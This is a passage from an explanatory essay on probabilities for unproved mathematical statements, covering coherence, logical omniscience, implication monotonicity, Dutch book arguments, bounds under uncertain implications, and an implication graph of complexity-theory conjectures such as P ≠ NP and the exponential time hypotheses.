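# Probabilities for unproven mathematics: implication monotonicity and the merging of equivalent statements

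## Giving a probability to a statement nobody has proved

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth some axioms or a computation already settle, but which the reasoner has not worked out. The standard example is a remote digit of pi, such as the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit. Nothing about this digit is random, and anyone who computed it would get the same answer, but nobody has the computing power to do so. People therefore give probability one half to the digit being odd and one tenth to its being a 7, and it is hard to see what else they should say. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that they can't even support these probabilities with a theorem, because the normality of pi (roughly, that every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence) is an open problem.

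Mathematicians also assign probabilities to unproved statements in their work. For example, Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable guess for the probability that a huge number N is prime, before any trial division. This guess comes from the prime number theorem, and for a number near 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 1 in 230. Once we notice that N ends in a 3, we know that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and the guess rises to about 1 in 92. The guess changes after a moment's more thought, without any new observation of the world.

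*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty that thinking can resolve from uncertainty that requires observation, using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case they have to look at the coin. They may also be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and they haven't worked it out, which they can do only by thinking.

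### What the number can mean

A probability of one half for a statement about a digit of pi can't be a frequency over repeated trials, because the digit is the same every time it is computed. The probability can still be read as a price or as a degree of belief. If it is a price, a reasoner who gives the statement 50% will buy or sell, at 50 cents, a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If it is a degree of belief, it measures how far the reasoner would rely on the statement when deciding what to do or what to try to prove next. The price is mostly a way to make the degree of belief visible, and the two rarely differ in practice.

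The market price of a real bet on a conjecture can differ from the probability that the conjecture is true, because the bet pays only when someone proves or refutes it. The price therefore also depends on how soon people expect that to happen. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero (and through that about how the primes thin out), was an open problem until November 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that it was true. Yet superforecasters had put only a 10% chance on anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year (the Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars). These opinions are compatible, because the first is about whether the hypothesis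 is true and the second is about whether anyone would solve a problem by a deadline. The relevant price here is that of an idealised share, which an all-knowing referee would pay out on at once.

A harder question is whether a single probability for an unproved statement can be right or wrong at all. The blog post *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) treats a probability as the output of an approximation algorithm, used when the exact answer takes too much computation. On that view, one statement is not enough to test the algorithm. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the best algorithm for it alone is a program that prints "1", which is fast and perfectly accurate but involves no mathematical reasoning. One can instead grade a reasoner on a family of similar statements. If it gives 10% to each of a thousand claims about remote digits, about a hundred of them should turn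 out true. A famous conjecture has no such family, or at least none that everyone would accept.

It is hard to say how much new evidence should change the probability of an unproved statement. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs are exactly 2 apart, as 11 and 13 are, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that Zhang's theorem tempted them to believe it more. They ask how much more but don't answer. By 2014 other mathematicians had brought the 70 million down to 246, and in September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su announced a bound of 186, which he had found with an OpenAI model. The falling bounds are a poor measure of progress toward a proof of the conjecture. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, an interview for China Science Daily, Su told 韩 (2026) that the known methods run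 into a structural obstacle well before 2, and that his own result doesn't remove it. Zhang's theorem plausibly justified a real shift in belief and Su's hardly any, but no formula gives either amount.

So it is hard to criticise a single probability on its own, but much easier to criticise how several probabilities relate to each other. Someone who gives 70% to "the digit is odd" and 50% to "the digit is even" has made a mistake, whatever the digit is. Describing this kind of mistake exactly requires a few definitions.

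### The vocabulary

The *base theory* is the set of axioms and proved theorems that the reasoner takes as given. For questions about primes, it contains the axioms of arithmetic, the fact that 1+1=2, and Zhang's theorem.

*A implies B* when one can prove from the base theory that if A holds, so does B. In 1849 Polignac conjectured that every positive even number occurs infinitely often as the gap between consecutive primes. The twin prime conjecture is the case where the gap is 2, so Polignac's conjecture implies it. The proof of this implication takes one line, even though both conjectures remain unproved.

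The *conditional* A → B is the sentence "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false. Because it is a sentence, it has its own probability as long as nobody has proved it. An example is "If the twin prime conjecture holds, so does Polignac's conjecture."

The statement A → B counts as true whenever A is false, so it can be probable even if A has nothing to do with B. For example, "if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, then the twin prime conjecture is false" should have a probability of at least 0.9, because the digit is probably not a 7. The probability of A → B is therefore not the same as the probability of B given A.

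A *truth assignment* marks each statement on a list as true or false. Two statements have four truth assignments, and n statements have 2ⁿ. Some are logically impossible given the base theory, such as any assignment that makes Polignac's conjecture true and the twin prime conjecture false.

A *joint distribution* gives a probability to every truth assignment, with the total equal to 1. Here is one for the two conjectures, with invented numbers:

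| Polignac's conjecture | Twin prime conjecture | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.80 |
| true | false | 0 |
| false | true | 0.12 |
| false | false | 0.08 |

Every other probability is a sum of rows in the table. Polignac's conjecture has probability 0.80, and the twin prime conjecture has 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92. The conditional from twin primes to Polignac is false only in the third row, so its probability is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The converse is false only in the second row, which has probability 0, so its probability is 1, as it should be for a proved statement.

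Probabilities are *coherent* when a single distribution over the logically possible truth assignments could produce them. The 0.80, 0.92 and 0.88 are coherent because the distribution in the table produces them. The 70% for odd and 50% for even are incoherent because no distribution could produce both.

Yuan gives an equivalent definition with three rules. A trivially true sentence, such as 0=0, has probability 1. Equivalent statements have equal probabilities. For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). A theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman connects the two definitions. If every statement of the base theory has probability 1, the three rules hold exactly when the probabilities come from a distribution over *models*, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms are true. P(A) is then the chance that A is true in a model drawn at random.

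### True, provable, proved

It is easy to run together three claims about a conditional.

The weakest claim is that A → B is *true*, which rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is odd, then "if 1+1=2, the digit is odd" is true, even though addition has no particular bearing on the digit.

The second claim is that A → B is *provable*, meaning that a derivation from the base theory exists, whether or not anybody has written it down. If A and B are about particular digits of pi, a true A → B is always provable, because computing the digits proves it. For other statements, A → B can be true without being provable. Suppose the base theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the statement is "if 1+1=2, Peano arithmetic is consistent". Nearly every mathematician takes this to be true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness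 theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove it unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Here, "A implies B" always means that A → B is provable.

The last claim, that A → B is *known to be proved*, is about a particular reasoner on a particular date. The following sections call A → B a known implication only when this claim is true.

The Riemann hypothesis, which can be written as the implication "if 1+1=2, the Riemann hypothesis holds", went through the last step in about a day. At the start of November 2026 it was already true and provable, but mathematicians at large knew neither fact. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. While others were still checking the proof, the Oxford mathematician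 James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was correct, according to a press report that Off the Kuff reposted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He added that one has to make sure a Lean proof proves the intended statement.

On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). To address Maynard's worry, they had written out the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, had accepted the exported proof. Using different checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new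 results* (Hindustan Times) explains.

*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reported in December that Maynard also noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Knowing that a proof exists is still enough to move the Riemann hypothesis off any list of unproven statements and into the base theory. Judging that a statement has been proved is always an empirical matter, dependent on software or referees, so a little doubt remains. The calculations ignore that doubt and use a probability of 1.

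### Why coherence leaves nothing to be unsure about

Now the central difficulty. Let T be any theorem of the base theory, however deep, and whether or not anyone has found its proof.

1. From the base theory one can prove T, and one can prove 0=0. So each of them implies the other, and they are equivalent.
2. Equivalent statements get equal probabilities, so P(T) = P(0=0).
3. P(0=0) = 1, so P(T) = 1.

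If the base theory refutes T, then "not T" is a theorem, it gets 1, and T gets 0.

Following a proof one step at a time gives the same result. Suppose that A and A → B both have probability 1. The conditional fails only when A holds and B doesn't, so P(A and not B) = 0. By the third rule, P(A and B) = P(A) − P(A and not B) = 1. B is true whenever "A and B" is, so B also has probability 1. Since the axioms have probability 1, repeating this argument at each step where the proof infers B from A and A → B shows that the last line has probability 1 too.

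The length of a proof doesn't affect the probability that coherence requires for its conclusion. Patrick Suppes proved that a conclusion's uncertainty (1 minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. If the premises are axioms with uncertainty zero, that sum is zero whether the proof has three lines or 17 million. Maynard's missing one or two percent was doubt about whether the file was a proof, and coherent probabilities can't include that doubt. Relative to the axioms that Lean uses, the only coherent probability for the Riemann hypothesis was 1 in both 1859 and 2026.

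Coherence requires certainty about every digit of pi, including those nobody has computed. Of the ten claims "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 0", "is 1" and so on, one is provable and the other nine are refutable, so the provable one must get probability 1 and the others 0. The sensible answer of one tenth each is incoherent, even though the ten probabilities add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues, who trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, point out that if a claim about a digit is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1+1=2. A coherent reasoner can be uncertain only about statements that the base theory neither proves nor refutes. Someone who starts from Peano arithmetic may coherently be 95% sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but not 95% sure of the result of a long multiplication.

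Full coherence requires *logical omniscience*, knowledge of every logical consequence of what one accepts. The traditional defence of coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent reasoner bets that the reasoner will accept and is certain to lose. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that, on de Finetti's formulation, the bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The bookmaker works out the digit, buys the right share for ten cents and collects a dollar. This seems a poor proof of irrationality, because a bettor who loses to someone who has already heard the result of the race has shown ignorance rather than inconsistent opinions about the horses.

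Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, present an argument that tries to show that the probability of one half is itself absurd. It goes roughly as follows. Suppose each parity of the digit has probability 0.5. One of the parities, call it Q, is false, and a false statement of this kind implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The bettor therefore has a 0.5 chance of a billion dollars and should pay up to half a billion to play. This conclusion is ridiculous, and the distinction between "provable" and "known to be proved" shows that the argument needs Q to mean two things at once. If Q means "odd", its probability is 0.5, but the reasoner has no idea whether it implies a fortune, because that depends on the digit. Q certainly implies everything if it means "whichever parity the digit does not have", but then its probability is 0. An implication gives the reasoner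 no reason to abandon the probability of one half until somebody finds it.

A reasonable place to start is to apply the rules of coherence to known implications, since the reasoner already has their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed relaxations of this general kind. They also note that such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found. There are more ambitious answers for reasoners with limited time, but they depend on the simple case.

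In the simple case, someone is given a list of unproven statements and has to assign a probability to each. The list might contain the twin prime conjecture, Polignac's conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 6 apart, the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture (a technical statement about how evenly primes spread out, from which Terence Tao and others derived that bound of 6), and the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even. The person starts with a first guess at each probability and a handful of proofs that connect some of the statements to others.

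## Why a consequence is at least as probable as what implies it

The person with the list knows the one-line proof that Polignac's conjecture implies the twin prime conjecture. So even before looking at any evidence, they must give the twin prime conjecture at least as much probability as Polignac's. The general rule is *implication monotonicity*: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

The rule follows from additivity, the principle that P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

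1. B can be true along with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A).
2. A implies B, so A can't be true while B is false. That makes P(A and not B) = 0, and therefore P(A) = P(A and B).
3. Putting P(A) in place of P(A and B) in the first line gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term is a probability and can't be negative, so P(B) ≥ P(A).

In the invented table for the two conjectures, the twin prime conjecture has probability 0.92 and Polignac's has 0.80. The difference, 0.12, is the probability that the twin prime conjecture holds and Polignac's fails. Whenever one statement implies another, their probabilities differ by the probability that the second holds and the first fails. For readers who dislike algebra, Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates monotonicity with two concentric circles, where the inner one (A) can't have a larger area than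 the outer one (B). Some authors, including Hosni and Landes (2023) in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, list monotonicity as an axiom alongside additivity. Hosni and Landes admit that this makes the list slightly redundant.

Step 2 uses the proof that A implies B. Someone who hasn't found that proof may have put some probability on "A and not B", and they can't discover from the arithmetic alone that it should be zero.

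If A and B imply each other, then P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(A), so the two probabilities are equal. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. It is equivalent to the claim that every whole number above 5 is a sum of three primes, although that claim looks stronger because it also covers odd numbers. If the two-prime claim is true, subtracting 2 from an even number above 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number above 2. That number is a sum of two primes, so the original is a sum of three. Conversely, if the three-prime claim is true and n is an even number above 2, then n + 2 is a sum of three primes. These can't all be odd because their sum is even, so one of them is 2 and the other two add up to n. Anyone who has followed this proof and gives one claim 90% and the other 85% has to change at least one of the numbers.

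### Stronger conjectures, conjunctions and disjunctions

Mathematicians call A *stronger* than B when A implies B and the converse fails or is unproved. A stronger conjecture can't be more probable than a weaker one that it implies. On the list from the previous section, Polignac's conjecture implies the twin prime conjecture, which implies that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 6 apart, so the probabilities can't fall along that chain. The generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture also implies the bound of 6. The bound must therefore be at least as probable as the statement that the twin prime conjecture or the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, and that statement can be much more probable than either conjecture alone.

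"A and B" implies A and implies B, so a conjunction is at most as probable as its less probable part. People often judge a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. A and B each imply "A or B", so a disjunction is at least as probable as its more probable part.

The probability of "A and B" must also be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and the probability of "A or B" can be at most P(A) + P(B). Hosni and Landes credit these limits to work by Maurice Fréchet in 1935. Edgington explains the limit for conjunctions with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7, and they can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. The lengths represent the probabilities of A and B, and the overlap represents the probability of "A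 and B".

### A bet that loses in every case

A betting argument also supports monotonicity. Let A be Polignac's conjecture and B the twin prime conjecture, and suppose a reasoner who knows that A implies B gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4. The reasoner is then willing to buy a one-dollar share in A for 60 cents and sell one in B for 40 cents, with the all-knowing referee settling both at once. If a bookmaker proposes both trades, the reasoner accepts and is down 20 cents before the referee settles them.

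| Outcome | Cost of the two trades | Received on A | Paid out on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| B true, A false | −0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| A and B both false | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The reasoner would make 80 cents if A were true and B false, but that is the one case the proof excludes.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. A Dutch book argument for a rule also needs the converse, that no Dutch book can be made against people who obey the rule. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the argument would be worthless without it: everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but so will everyone who obeys it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the general converse in 1955. To see why it holds for two statements, suppose the prices are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. These prices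 imply probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three rows of the table. Weighted by those probabilities, the results of any combination of trades at these prices average zero, so they can't all be losses.

The Dutch book argument relies on two premises about pricing, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates. The first is that a person with credence p in a statement should pay p dollars for a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The second, the "package principle", is that a person should value a set of bets at the sum of what they would pay for each. The argument also assumes that accepting a certain loss is irrational and, in this case, that the reasoner knows the implication.

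Critics have attacked all of these except the last. Money isn't equally useful in every amount, so the prices people accept for bets can differ from their degrees of belief. Hájek mentions a person who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at terrible odds to get it. The package principle has a similar problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a man has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might take either of two two-dollar bets, but he won't take both and risk walking home. The reasoner can also refuse to bet. Hájek compares the mere possibility of meeting such a bookmaker to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which every visitor faces but which isn't much of a reason to stay away.

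The prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. If someone buys A from the reasoner at 60 cents and sells the reasoner B at 40, the reasoner gains at least 20 cents in every outcome. Hájek calls the resulting argument for breaking the rules of probability the "Czech book" argument. He repairs the sure-loss argument by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people then also accept any sure gain they are offered, so incoherence gives no advantage, and only incoherent people accept a sure loss.

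A more serious objection is that losing money is a practical fault, which doesn't show that the opinions behind the bets are unreasonable. The philosopher David Christensen, whose work Hájek surveys, imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people for incoherent probabilities. The threat of torture would be an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but it wouldn't make incoherent opinions any less reasonable as opinions. Christensen also considers someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q", which violates monotonicity, and doubts that the basic problem is a defect in the person's preferences. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects all arguments that judge attitudes by the choices they lead to.

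Defenders mostly reply that the bookmaker is a dramatic device. On this reading, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt trace to Ramsey, the real fault is that the reasoner values the same thing differently under different descriptions, and the lost money only makes this visible. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* defends the argument in this way, but claims only that it deserves more attention than most critics allow, not that everyone must accept its conclusion. Hájek answers that equivalent sentences are still different sentences, and that failing to notice their equivalence may be an oversight rather than an inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard that it has been proved. Such a person doesn't obviously hold conflicting opinions. This is a good defense of people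 who don't know the relevant logic, but it does little to excuse our reasoner, who has the proof that A implies B.

The argument for monotonicity can do without most of the disputed premises. If A implies B, a share in B pays whenever a share in A does. Someone who knows this and would still rather own the share in A prefers a ticket that can never do better than the other and may do worse. This argument needs no bookmaker, package principle or exact prices, only a person who prefers more money to less and whose beliefs guide which ticket they choose. It still involves preferences, so it wouldn't satisfy Christensen. But his own example suggests that the best answer to him is to leave out the bets altogether. Every way for P to be true is a way for "P or Q" to be true, so P can't be more probable than "P or Q".

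### When the implication is itself uncertain

So far the reasoner has had a proof that A implies B. Often there is only a draft that nobody has refereed, or a sketch with a gap in it. The conditional A → B ("not A, or B") then has a probability q below 1. The rule weakens to

P(A) + q − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ q.

Let q be the probability of A → B. This implication is false only when A is true and B is false, so P(A and not B) = 1 − q. Subtracting this from P(A) leaves P(A and B) = P(A) + q − 1. Since "A and B" implies B, monotonicity gives the lower bound P(B) ≥ P(A) + q − 1. B also implies A → B, so monotonicity gives the upper bound P(B) ≤ q.

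Suppose the reasoner gives A probability 0.7 and the conditional probability 0.9. Then "A and not B" has probability 0.1 and "A and B" has 0.6. The remaining 0.3 belongs to the cases where A is false, and neither number constrains B there. P(B) can therefore range from 0.6, if B is false in all of those cases, to 0.9, if B is true in all of them. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − P(A), the probability that A is false. If the conditional has probability q = 1, the lower bound is P(A), as in the original rule.

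Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, derives the same bounds geometrically. He plots each of the four combinations of truth values for A and B as a point whose coordinates are the truth values of A, A → B and B (1 for true, 0 for false). The coherent triples of probabilities are exactly the points of the solid with these four points as corners. Once P(A) and q are fixed, the lowest and highest points of the solid at those values give the limits on P(B). He also describes an approximation that puts P(B) halfway between these limits, which is 0.75 in this example. That is a reasonable default, but it adds an assumption about the cases where A is false.

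The reasoner can avoid the assumption by also supplying the probability of the converse. Nilsson gives the identity P(B) = P(A) + P(A → B) − P(B → A). For the two prime conjectures, the table had 1 for the conditional from Polignac to twin primes and 0.88 for its converse, so the identity correctly gives P(B) = 0.80 + 1 − 0.88 = 0.92.

### Adams's result on uncertain premises

The lower bound is a special case of Suppes's theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. In the example, A has an uncertainty of 0.3 and the conditional has 0.1, so B's uncertainty is at most 0.4. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning on this theorem. The previous section used only the case where the premises are certain.

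The premises jointly imply the conclusion, so by monotonicity the conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises. That conjunction is false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. So if two premises each have probability 99%, the conclusion has probability at least 98%.

Edgington adds that the argument needn't be valid in a formal system, as long as the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. Someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. This limit doesn't apply if the three are playing tennis, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

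With many premises, the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, capped at 1. In a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each premise of the form "ticket n won't win" is almost certain, yet the conclusion that no ticket will win is false. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a related problem, in which adding premises to a standard form of argument can widen the range of probabilities open to the conclusion.

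A conjecture might follow from a hundred unchecked lemmas, each 99% certain. These probabilities alone don't guarantee that the conjecture's probability is above zero, because the lemmas' uncertainties add up to 1. If errors in the lemmas were independent, all hundred would hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the conjecture would be at least that probable. But Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption that doesn't follow from logic, and it seems doubtful for lemmas by the same author.

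Redundancy helps much more. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10 and the bound is useless. The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" fails only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. On average about 6.3 of them are wrong, so the chance of 30 or more can't exceed 6.3/30, or 21%, even if the errors are not independent. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable. A theorem with several separate proofs benefits in the same way, because it is still proved if a lemma in one of them is false.

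### Why P(A → B) is not P(B given A)

The probability of B *given* A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is also true, or P(A and B) / P(A). It is how confident you would be of B if A turned out to be true. In the numerical example it is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, while P(A → B) is 0.9.

P(A → B) and P(B | A) can be much further apart. An example is the statement from the previous section, "if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, then the twin prime conjecture is false". Suppose the digit has a 0.1 chance of being a 7, the twin prime conjecture has probability 0.92, and the two are independent. The conditional is false only if the digit is a 7 and the twin prime conjecture is true, which has probability 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092, so P(A → B) = 0.908. But P(B | A), the probability that the twin prime conjecture is false given that the digit is a 7, is only 0.08.

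The general relation is

1 − P(A → B) = P(A) × (1 − P(B given A)).

The factor P(A) on the right-hand side is at most 1, so P(A → B) is never below P(B given A). The difference can be large when A is improbable. If P(A) is above 0, the two are equal when A is certain or when B is certain given A. For a known implication, both are therefore 1. The distinction matters a great deal for an unproved implication, because a high P(A → B) may reflect only doubt about A.

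This is one reason for distrusting A → B as a translation of the ordinary "if". Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, argues that analysing everyday conditionals with standard propositional logic leads to fallacies. For example, propositional logic lets us infer "if A, then B" from the falsity of A alone, and hardly anyone would accept that inference about the digit and the twin primes. Someone who collects probabilities from experts should therefore specify whether they are asking for P(B given A) or P(A → B), because the two give different bounds on P(B). If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B given A) = 0.9, then P(A and B) = 0.63, and P(B) lies between 0.63 and 0.93. If the expert instead meant that P(A → B) = 0.9, then P(B) lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

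### What the rule leaves open

Monotonicity puts probabilities in order but doesn't set their size. Polignac's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture could have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.92, 0.03 and 0.04, or 0.5 each without violating it. Assigning one half to every conjecture on a list also satisfies the rule, however many implications connect them. Nor does the rule determine the gap between two probabilities. When A implies B, that gap is P(B and not A), and the proof of the implication gives no information about it.

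The rule holds however much evidence there is for a conjecture, because no step of its derivation depends on evidence. Suppose a conjecture A has massive numerical support and an obscure consequence B that nobody has ever tested. Whatever makes A probable makes B at least as probable, even though it may feel natural to trust A more. Support for B doesn't carry over to A in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is "quite a bit of evidence" for the twin prime conjecture, which follows from Polignac's conjecture. However strong that evidence is, it only sets an upper limit on the probability of Polignac's conjecture.

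Suppose a new result persuades the reasoner to raise the probability of Polignac's conjecture from 0.80 to 0.95, while the twin prime conjecture stays at 0.92. This is a mistake, because Polignac's conjecture implies the twin prime conjecture and so can't be more probable. The reasoner may have judged the new result correctly but forgotten to raise the twin prime conjecture as well, or they may have been too impressed by the result and made 0.95 too high. Monotonicity doesn't determine which, so the reasoner has to correct the mistake based on how much they trusted each number.

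## Mapping known implications and merging equivalent statements

Two conjectures and one implication are easy to keep in mind. Twenty conjectures make 380 ordered pairs, and anyone who compares them from memory will overlook some implications. It helps to draw an *implication graph*, with a point for each statement and an arrow from A to B for each known implication. The steps are:

1. Fix the base theory.
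2. State each conjecture exactly.
3. Draw an arrow for each known implication.
4. Add the arrows that follow by chaining. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
5. Find every set of statements that a cycle of arrows connects.
6. Replace each of these sets with one true-or-false variable, the *merged variable*.

If arrows lead from A to B and back to A, each statement on the way implies all the others. These statements form an *equivalence class* and must have the same probability, so one variable can represent them all.

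Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, is a good field to map because its researchers have proved many implications between conjectures but few of the conjectures themselves. One researcher has also published his probabilities for conjectures in the field.

### Eight conjectures about computation

The base theory here is ordinary set theory together with the proved theorems of the field.

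The best-known conjecture is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and P ≠ NP is the conjecture that NP also contains problems outside P.

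A second statement is that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula becomes true under some setting of its variables. It belongs to NP because an algorithm can check such a setting in polynomial time. It is also *NP-complete* because an algorithm can translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time, as Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s.

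The third is that NP-intermediate problems exist. These would be problems in NP that are neither in P nor NP-complete.

Two more conjectures are about how long SAT takes. In k-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each containing at most k variables or negated variables, and every clause must have at least one true entry. Trying all the settings of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Ryan Williams explained an easy improvement for 3-SAT to Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*. Only seven of the eight settings of a clause's three variables make it true, so an algorithm that works clause by clause needs seven branches where brute force needs eight. That takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91ⁿ. The best deterministic 3-SAT algorithm listed in Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* takes about 1.328ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.41n).

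Let s_k be the infimum of the values s for which some algorithm solves k-SAT on n variables in time about 2^(sn). Known algorithms show that s₃ is at most 0.41. The *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) is the claim that s₃ > 0. The *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is the claim that s_k approaches 1 as k grows, so that no algorithm improves on brute force by a fixed exponential factor for every k. The known algorithms fit this pattern. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, gives a running time of about 2^(n − n/k), in which the saving of n/k shrinks as k grows.

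ETH shows why step 2 requires exact statements. Many texts define it as the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. This claim follows from s₃ > 0, but the converse needs a further argument. If s₃ = 0, there is an algorithm for each small exponent, but these may all be different, and a 2^(o(n)) bound requires a single algorithm. Until the reasoner has such an argument, the two versions need separate points.

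The last three conjectures are NP ≠ coNP, NEXP ≠ coNEXP and NEXP ≠ EXP. EXP and NEXP are defined like P and NP, but with exponential time in place of polynomial time. coNP and coNEXP contain the problems whose "no" answers have checkable proofs.

Nine proofs connect the eight statements:

- **SETH implies ETH.** This isn't immediate, because s₃ might be 0 while the later rates approach 1. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane excluded this by proving that if s₃ is 0, so is every s_k.
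- **ETH implies that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.** Such an algorithm would also solve 3-SAT, and s₃ would be 0.
- **If SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, then P ≠ NP,** because SAT is in NP.
- **If P ≠ NP, then NP-intermediate problems exist.** This is Ladner's theorem, from 1975. Richard Ladner built an artificial problem that copies SAT at some input lengths and is trivial at others, with the stretches chosen so that the result is too hard for P and too easy to be NP-complete.
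- **If NP-intermediate problems exist, then SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.** With such an algorithm every problem in NP would be in P, and none could be intermediate.
- **NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP.** An algorithm that decides a problem also decides the reversed problem, since one can flip its answers. So if P = NP, then NP = coNP.
- **NEXP ≠ coNEXP implies NEXP ≠ EXP,** by the same flipping of answers.
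- **NEXP ≠ coNEXP implies NP ≠ coNP.** Suppose NP = coNP. Take a problem in coNEXP and add exponentially many blanks to each input. Exponential time in the old length is polynomial time in the new length, so the padded problem is in coNP and therefore in NP. A machine with exponential time can add the blanks itself, which puts the original problem in NEXP. The same argument works in the other direction.
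- **NEXP ≠ EXP implies P ≠ NP,** again by padding.

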